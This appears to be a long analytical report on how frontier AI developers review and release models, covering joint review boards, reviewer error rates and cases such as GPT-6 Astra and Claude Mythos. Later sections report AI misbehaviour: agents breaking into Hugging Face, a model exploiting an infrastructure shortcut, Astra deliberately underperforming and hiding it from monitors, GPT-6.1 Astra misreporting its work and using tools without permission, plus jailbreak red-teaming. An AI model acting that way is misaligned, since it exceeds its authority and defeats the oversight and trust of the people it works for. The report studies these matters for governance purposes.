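The one-third rule covers only fine-tuning by Microsoft, not by customers. OpenAI's framework treats the decision to offer fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new review, but likewise does not require one for each customer's version. Reviewing thousands of customers' versions would hardly be practical, so the review of the fine-tuning option has to cover the worst that customers might do with it, ideally by having testers fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks.

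### A partner's product

When a cloud company offers another developer's model, either company could review it. Under the arrangement Microsoft described in 2023, the joint board reviewed a model first, and Microsoft then did its own review. The two reviews can find different problems, because a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe when it can send emails or run code.

Microsoft's current framework does not apply to another developer's model merely because Microsoft hosts it or builds it into a product, so the developer's own review now has to be the main safeguard against catastrophic risks.

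A host can still add protection without repeating the developer's tests. Microsoft turned on its own harmful-content filter by default when it offered Meta's Llama 2 models on its platform in 2023. Such a filter protects only people who use the model through that platform and leave the filter on.

#### What the partner learns

Companies that build on Microsoft's own models should receive documentation of each model's abilities, limits and prohibited uses. The documentation includes summaries of the test results and safeguards, and may list tasks essential for a High or Critical rating that the model reliably fails. Microsoft also shares suggestions for testing the finished system.

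This is useful, but a summary may leave out what a particular partner most needs to know. A company that wants to connect a model to protein-design software, for instance, should find out whether the original testers gave the model similar software, because a rating of Medium would not include that information.

Microsoft warns that some remaining risks, such as bias, depend on where and how people use a model, and that the company deploying it will probably have to evaluate them. That is reasonable for bias, since a bank or hospital knows its own users best, but it would work poorly for biological weapons, which few of those companies could test for.

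The framework does not specify what information Microsoft must receive when it hosts another developer's model. Under the joint board, Microsoft's staff helped prepare detailed records of the risks and tests, so they presumably learned more than an ordinary customer would.

#### New tools and missing safeguards

The original review may cover some of the tools that a partner adds, because OpenAI tests its models with the best tools available. It is less likely to cover unusual equipment, such as a laboratory robot or a power company's control system. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when a change in how people use a model, such as a "significant" new feature, means the old reports no longer apply. The indicators Microsoft checks every six months are also meant to detect improvements from new tools, though general benchmarks may not show what a model can do with one partner's equipment.

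Removing a safeguard is a stronger reason for a new review. OpenAI bases its approval on a report about the safeguards planned for a particular deployment, and Microsoft assumes its protections are in place when it assigns its second risk score. If a partner switches off the misuse filter, neither finding still describes the product. Both companies' general rules on changed conditions should then apply, although neither framework mentions this case.

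For those rules to work, the developer has to know what the partner has done. The developer might spot a sudden change in how the partner uses the model, but it cannot see every tool connected to the model. Microsoft gives customers a way to report concerns, but a contract could go further and require them to report changes. At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the scaling policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review could lead Anthropic to reject an agreement that allowed weaker safeguards, but it does not test the partner's finished product.

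Under OpenAI's rules, releasing a model through a partner's product does not by itself trigger a review. Offering Astra through Amazon with the same safeguards would not necessarily require another review, but offering it without OpenAI's misuse detection probably would. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions new integrations that increase risk, but only those into OpenAI's own systems.

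### Publication of the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further. OpenAI's framework lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new review. Microsoft's does not, but it gives the ability to fine-tune a model as an example of a material change, and publishing the weights gives everyone that ability. Anthropic's timing rules do not mention releasing weights.

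Once a model's weights are public, a later review can do little to reduce the risk. If a check six months after release finds a dangerous ability, the developer can warn people and withhold its next model, but it cannot recall the copies. The review before release therefore has to allow for tools and training methods that do not yet exist, which requires a much larger safety buffer than would be needed for a model the developer can still switch off.

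## Who decides, and what does a second company add?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the company's own executives or internal councils decide whether to release a model after testing, and no other company has a vote. In 2023, however, Microsoft and OpenAI described a joint board whose approval each company needed, at least on paper, before releasing a model.

People who take part in a release decision may have the power to advise, delay or forbid. Executives can ignore advice. A delay holds up a release until the company meets some condition, so its strength depends on who judges whether the company has met it. Executives can end the delay when they like if they are the judges, but if the reviewers are, it can last indefinitely and amount to a ban.

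The table shows who does what. The entries for Anthropic are based on its October 2024 policy, which it has since revised, and those for Google DeepMind on its February 2025 framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Staff who test the model and plan safeguards | Staff who test the model before and after adding safeguards |
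| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body | No separate body | Staff, in a written case for deployment |
| Decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Can overrule | Board of directors and its safety committee | Board, under its ordinary powers | Not specified | Board, under its ordinary powers |
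| Hears about it | Safety committee, staff who ask, and the public | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company goes ahead | Governments, if a serious risk remains | Board, through its oversight, and the public |

### OpenAI's advisers and executives

OpenAI's Preparedness team used to assess the most extreme risks. The company disbanded it in late July 2026 and divided its work on biology and cybersecurity among other teams, according to iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that cites the Financial Times. The change may put testers closer to the engineers who know a model best, but OpenAI no longer has a separate team for the most severe risks.

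The test reports go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Either can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster" a decision.

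The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who kept objecting to launches could therefore lose their seat within a year. Still, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. Employees could therefore find out if an executive had rejected the group's advice.

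The group also decides whether the 2025 framework covers a model when that is unclear. This rule might have helped in the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. However, the leadership has the right to act without the group, so it can bypass the rule.

In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the group. That is looser than the framework, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. The wording may have changed only because OpenAI now also reviews models before internal use and so has many more decisions to make. The group's role may change again, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

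OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a decision point during training, which the joint board never had. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The guidelines list approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the idea but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power to stop a run would not belong to one level of management alone. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them.

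### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest check on OpenAI's executives is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that this would become an independent committee of its board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns.

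The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. That October, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee stayed with the foundation. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

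This gives the committee a veto. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine news report, describes the committee as having the last word on whether OpenAI releases new models. Normally, however, the chief executive decides, and the committee has to step in to change the result.

It is not publicly known whether the committee has ever halted a release, and Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025. The committee also depends on company leaders for its briefings, much as OpenAI's earlier directors did when Altman failed to mention the Bing test in India.

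#### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano, a prominent critic of the industry, joined the committee and the foundation's board in September 2026. While at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training models on people's judgements. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which later tested early versions of GPT-4. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Cadena 3 reports that he will continue to advise the US government on AI but will stay out of model evaluations and matters involving OpenAI.

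In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

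By that standard, Christiano's appointment is weak evidence that OpenAI's releases are safe. It should make the committee harder to mislead in a technical briefing, since Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher among the four members named in 2024. But Christiano has only one vote, and he can question only the evidence he sees.

### The other three companies

Microsoft's framework gives no committee explicit power to delay a release. The same executives check the evidence and approve the launch, subject to internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft lets employees report concerns anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation.

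Anthropic's 2024 policy left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors, but the policy did not give it a veto over individual models. Advance notice is still useful because it gives the directors time to intervene.

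Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal council to approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. It names several possible councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, but does not specify which would handle a given model. A council can in effect block a release by withholding approval. But the councils are part of the company, so their independence depends on how much its leaders respect a refusal.

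### What a second reviewer can catch

A reviewer from another company doesn't answer to the developer's chief executive. This independence is most useful when a launch date is close and the developer's own staff are under pressure to finish. The other company may also add to what the developer knows from training the model. A distributor such as Microsoft, for example, sees how customers use the product and how some abuse it.

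A joint board can also hold the developer and the distributor to the same standard. Without one, a developer could withhold a model while improving its safeguards, and its partner could still put the same model into a product. Something like this happened with the Bing test in India.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on the voting rule and on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses a serious flaw 20% of the time and blocks a safe model 10% of the time.

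| Arrangement | Flawed model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can block | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, the second wholly dependent on the first | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, either can approve alone | 36% | 1% |

If either reviewer can block a release, a flawed model gets through only when both miss the flaw, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the company needs only one approval and can seek it from either reviewer, it can release the model unless both catch the flaw, so a flawed model gets through 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. That is worse than the 20% with a single reviewer.

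A second reviewer's veto adds no benefit if that reviewer relies entirely on the first one's evidence. Rereading the developer's test results will not reveal a flaw that the tests missed, so the miss rate stays at 20%. Most real arrangements would fall between full reliance and full independence. If the second reviewer follows the first in half of all cases and judges independently in the rest, a flawed model gets through 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% of the time.

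A second veto also blocks more safe models, because the chance that at least one of two independent reviewers wrongly objects is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If 10 of 100 models were seriously flawed, one reviewer would, on average, release 2 flawed models and block 9 safe ones. Two independent reviewers, each with a veto, would release 0.4 flawed models and block about 17 safe ones.

The second reviewer therefore blocks about five extra safe models for each extra flawed one. That is a good trade if a flaw could help someone kill thousands of people, but not if the worst result is rude replies. Further testing can also clear a safe model that a reviewer has blocked, whereas a company may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

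These figures assume that the reviewers work as hard together as they would alone, but each may relax because the other will check. Two independent reviewers with vetoes do better than one careful reviewer, who misses 20% of flaws, only if each misses less than about 45%, since 0.45² is roughly 20%.

### Why the second company might not refuse

A partner can have strong reasons to approve a release. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group after the 2025 restructuring and sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, so it profits from a successful launch. Its reviewers may therefore face the same commercial pressure as OpenAI's. If so, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the miss rate would be closer to 20% than to 4%.

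The developer also holds most of the information. It knows what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved and which tests it tried and abandoned. Microsoft, which helped prepare the joint board's documents and could receive the models' weights, was better placed than most partners to run its own tests. The companies have not disclosed how much of its own testing it did. The review would be stronger if the second company chose and ran some tests before seeing the developer's results.

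A distributor that has contracted to offer a new model by a certain date could also have to pay damages, or lose access to the next model, if it refuses to offer this one. The companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance that refusing a model on safety grounds is not a breach of contract.

A partner might also refuse too readily. Microsoft develops its own models and competes with OpenAI for some customers, so it could use a safety veto to slow a rival's product. Requiring written reasons and setting a deadline for further tests would make such abuse harder. Neither measure would help if a company bypassed the board, as Microsoft did in India.

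### Testing a competitor's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different form of second review in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August, but neither could block the other's releases. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some of their usual external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

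OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It judged o3 to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better.

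The exercise was probably more independent than the joint board, because each company designed its own tests and had little commercial reason to overlook a competitor's flaws. However, a company usually knows best how to draw out its own models' abilities, so differences in the results may partly reflect each tester's unfamiliarity with the other company's models.

All of these models were already available to the public, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. Running such tests before release would mean showing a competitor an unfinished product and perhaps revealing its launch date. Independent assessors, whom some developers now allow inside the company, have the advantage of not being competitors.

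### The planned standards authority

A shared body could also give companies a neutral place to test. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

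The proposed body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test advanced models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who once led the White House science office.

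It had not been decided whether SAFA would test models itself. If it only writes benchmarks, each developer will still produce the evidence about its own models. If it runs its own tests, it could supply the independent evidence that makes a second review worthwhile. The reported plan does not give SAFA the power to stop a release, so even then it might only advise.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-government-backed body. A US government centre already evaluates frontier models, but people in the industry worry that it lacks the money and expertise to keep up.

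The plan models SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. But without a law behind it, SAFA could set rules only for companies that chose to join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

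Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. If Meta stays out, SAFA's members could lose customers to it whenever they hold a model back. An agreement among competitors to delay products may also raise antitrust problems. Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic slow its releases while OpenAI was being cautious, but because of such concerns, he did not ask Anthropic to announce or promise a slowdown.

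### Shared limits on capability

Altman and Brockman addressed the same competitive problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, their proposal of 30 November 2026. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training, which was separate from its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They added that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

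OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how reliably people and monitoring software can detect bad behaviour in a model. The proposal builds on an essay by Pachocki from a week earlier, which called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold.

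A shared limit could forbid a model that its own developer considered safe, which goes further than most company thresholds. But somebody would need the authority to apply it, and InfoCom points out that the proposal doesn't say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

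#### Why perplexity is hard to compare

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it uses alongside other tests and calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A lower value means better prediction, but perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. A token may be a whole word or part of one.

Suppose two models read the same passage of 1,000 characters and assign it exactly the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 400. One company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. Their perplexities are

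e^(400/250) = e^1.6 ≈ 5.0 and e^(400/200) = e^2 ≈ 7.4

The first model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. A shared limit barring models with a perplexity below 6 would stop only the first.

Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this problem, since both models then score 0.4 per character. But the companies would also have to use the same text, because a model that predicts computer code well may do worse on novels. If that text was in one model's training data, the model's score would overstate how well it predicts new text. Further training a model to be a helpful assistant can also make the comparison harder, because it may make the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

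An independent tester could reduce these problems by running every company's model on the same unpublished text. SAFA could do this if its founders gave it access to the models.

Even a perfectly comparable score would not reflect gains from better tools or more time to reason. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal would have to measure those gains, and the companies have not yet agreed on what those evaluations should be.

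## What happened when models reached a threshold?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that had reached a capability threshold or that they could not show were below one. In the first cases, which concerned biology, the companies added safeguards and released the models on the day they announced the finding. When cybersecurity became the main worry in 2026, they also began to limit who could use the most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI delayed a release.

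### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a stricter set of protections that it had not used before. The company had been able to rule out that earlier models had reached its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make biological and other weapons. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter standard without concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

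Part of the doubt came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, people using Opus 4 scored an average of 63% for their plans, about two and a half times the 25% average for people who had only the internet. But "not ruled out" is a fair description of this evidence, because the groups were small and someone with a good plan would still have to do the laboratory work.

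To meet the stricter standard, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check questions and answers, to block a narrow range of help with weapons. It also made Opus 4's weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. The finding did not restrict who could buy Opus 4, which customers could use from the day of the announcement. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, kept the ordinary protections.

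OpenAI reached a similar point two months later. On 17 July 2025, it began giving paying customers access to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, which it called a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company had outlined the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. For the agent, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations about biology and could ban users who persisted.

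Neither company announced a delay, but the thresholds may still have slowed their releases. OpenAI had been preparing since at least June, and a developer that gets its safeguards ready before it sets a launch date has no delay to announce. In the system cards published with the models, both companies explained the finding and the safeguards but did not say whether the model would otherwise have come out sooner.

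### Cybersecurity: the first High rating and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Decoder mentions the rating in *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The rating was again precautionary. OpenAI's models had improved rapidly at breaking into practice systems, but the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate an attack from start to finish.

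The rating affected who could use the model and how. Paying customers could use the model in OpenAI's own coding tools from the start, but developers who wanted to build it into their products had to wait. OpenAI also set up Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals verify their identity to get help that the model would refuse to others. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. With GPT-5.6, for example, it introduced classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

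Anthropic imposed a much tighter restriction in April 2026. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally, so it offered the model only to selected organisations that could use it to secure important software. AISI then found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

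The model continued to improve after this first test. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The April finding was therefore out of date by May. The limited release reduced the harm the outdated finding could do, because the newer version was not going straight to the public.

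Anthropic restricted the release on its own judgement. No formal threshold seems to have required this, since the company's policy has none for cyberattacks. At the time, it was the most restrictive of the release decisions described here.

OpenAI did have a formal threshold, but it released GPT-5.5, a model comparable to Mythos, more widely. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, which AISI took as a sign that gains in cyber capability were not limited to one family of models. The newer Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, but public access depended at least partly on how much each company trusted its safeguards.

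### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case and the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any area. OpenAI published its preliminary finding on 7 August 2026, the day after reaching it. That gave governments and security staff outside the company nearly four weeks' notice before the model came out.

#### The pauses in August

OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra during the summer, for more than one reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

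Reaching the threshold led to a narrower pause, which covered only internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI, the requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Software also had to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and alert security staff to risky behaviour.

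OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter requirements for the environments they would run in. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI acknowledges that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The threshold clearly contributed to this delay, but the Hugging Face incident would probably have slowed the company anyway.

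#### The evidence for the rating

On 1 September, OpenAI announced a final rating of Critical, which it based on its own tests, assessments by its experts and work by the outside laboratory Irregular.

Astra succeeded against more than the hardened browser. In another expert-led test, it found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to gain unauthorised privileges, all within 12 hours. OpenAI also gave it 22 challenges based on the kinds of software used to contain AI agents. Astra succeeded on 10, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown, so Astra could hardly have memorised the answers.

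Irregular's largest test had 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved at every level except the highest. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the challenges Irregular's experts find harder are not always harder for a model.

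Astra failed all seven Elite challenges. This is the best argument that OpenAI was too quick to call it Critical, since the threshold concerns hardened targets. But seven is a small sample, and by Wilson's formula, a model that fails all seven could still have an underlying success rate of up to about 35%. The result casts doubt on Astra's ability against the best-defended systems, but it cannot show that the model lacks that ability.

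Irregular also found that Astra was much better at breaking in than at staying hidden. On a set of smaller tasks, its average success rate was 100% for exploiting flaws and for simulated network attacks, but 52% for evading detection. A real attacker usually needs to break in and stay hidden. OpenAI's threshold does not mention evasion, so a model can be Critical even if its attacks are likely to be detected.

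Astra's other ratings were lower. It was rated High in biology, where it did not reach the trigger on any of the four current tests for Critical. It was rated below High in AI self-improvement.

#### How a Critical model could be released

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are sufficient. It also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them.

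In August, OpenAI publicly described pausing parts of the work, but not all of it. The company could argue that it introduced stricter requirements as soon as it had doubts, and that the model had not yet been rated Critical. A critic could reply that OpenAI says it treats a model as dangerous when it is unsure, so it should have stopped all the work until the requirements were finished. The framework does not clearly settle who is right.

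A more serious weakness is that OpenAI worked out many of the requirements for a Critical model when it already had one and wanted to release it. OpenAI then decided for itself that it had met them. It says its advisers and leadership followed the framework's usual procedure, but "sufficient" had no numerical definition, and outsiders can read only a summary of the internal report on the safeguards.

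The safeguards had to address both the danger that someone would use Astra for an attack and the danger that Astra would do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

For the first, OpenAI relied on refusals and misuse detection, and four private companies tried to get around these protections. They had more access than ordinary customers, including feedback on which layer had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which the company says it has addressed. Finding them is an encouraging sign about the testing, but it also suggests that there are more to find.

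For the second, OpenAI relied mainly on training Astra to stay within its instructions. In one test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. With its safeguards off, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on that test, so the result is good evidence of an improvement, but the test covers only one kind of temptation.

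As a backup, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it with tools, and can pause or end a task that looks unauthorised. But the monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra may do some harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but cannot connect the requests or stop the work automatically.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. In a similar coding test, part of OpenAI's production monitoring caught about 2%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Monitors that can see the model's actions do much better against more obvious misconduct, such as attacking forbidden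 systems. But because OpenAI is now less likely to notice misbehaviour, the case for release depends more on Astra behaving well.

#### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra to the public with its full cyber safeguards on. At launch, customers could use it for defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to extend access for more advanced work from its first testers to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

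In OpenAI's tests with the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

In practice, OpenAI released two versions of the same ability. This is a sensible compromise, since defenders often need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw matters. It also makes vetting an important safeguard, because a criminal who took over a trusted account would get past most of the refusals. OpenAI includes this danger in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use the programme.

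OpenAI also expected the safeguards to inconvenience honest users more at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long tasks. It accepted this inconvenience to reduce the risk, which is some evidence that the Critical rating changed its behaviour.

#### The AISI test

AISI published the results of an outside test on 1 December 2026, three months after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building the network with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted way in. The testers told each model what to obtain but not how.

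Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated technical problem. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, far less than a company would pay a team of experts to do the same work.

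Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. People who study these models full time therefore underestimated them, which is a good argument for the safety buffers that developers are reluctant to specify.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards.
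- The network had automated defences but no people watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to earn, although they still had no login details.
- The network was small and did not use cloud services, as most companies now do.
- One of the operating system's protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stresses the setup error, because breaking into a network is a different task from taking it over once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. It also regards the results as a minimum, since the models might do better with improved tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them.

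The results are impressively consistent but come from only one network. By Wilson's formula, 11 successes in 11 runs suggest an underlying success rate of at least 74% under the same conditions. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't show how Astra would do against a differently built network or an alert security team. The NCSC's Peter Haigh similarly warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilitie*.

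CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, explains that AISI nevertheless considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This behaviour fits the second of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical particularly well, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets by a model with only a broad goal. OpenAI's own evidence had been strongest on the first condition, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, so the two sets of tests together support the rating better than either does alone.

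AISI's results do not show that OpenAI was right to release Astra. AISI measured what the models can do with the safeguards off, while the release depended on what customers can get them to do. OpenAI made this distinction in its reply, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes those protections more important, because AISI has confirmed how dangerous the model would be without them.

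### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on two kinds of behaviour.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done during a task. It also acted without permission, continuing with tasks when it should have asked the user and sometimes turning to outside tools or services even when using them might be unsafe.

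These faults may partly result from an improvement in the model's persistence. It had become less likely to give up before finishing a job, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles without also pushing past its limits. A customer who asks for a report wants the model to try again when a website fails to load, but not to use someone else's password. Training that rewards finishing the report may encourage both.

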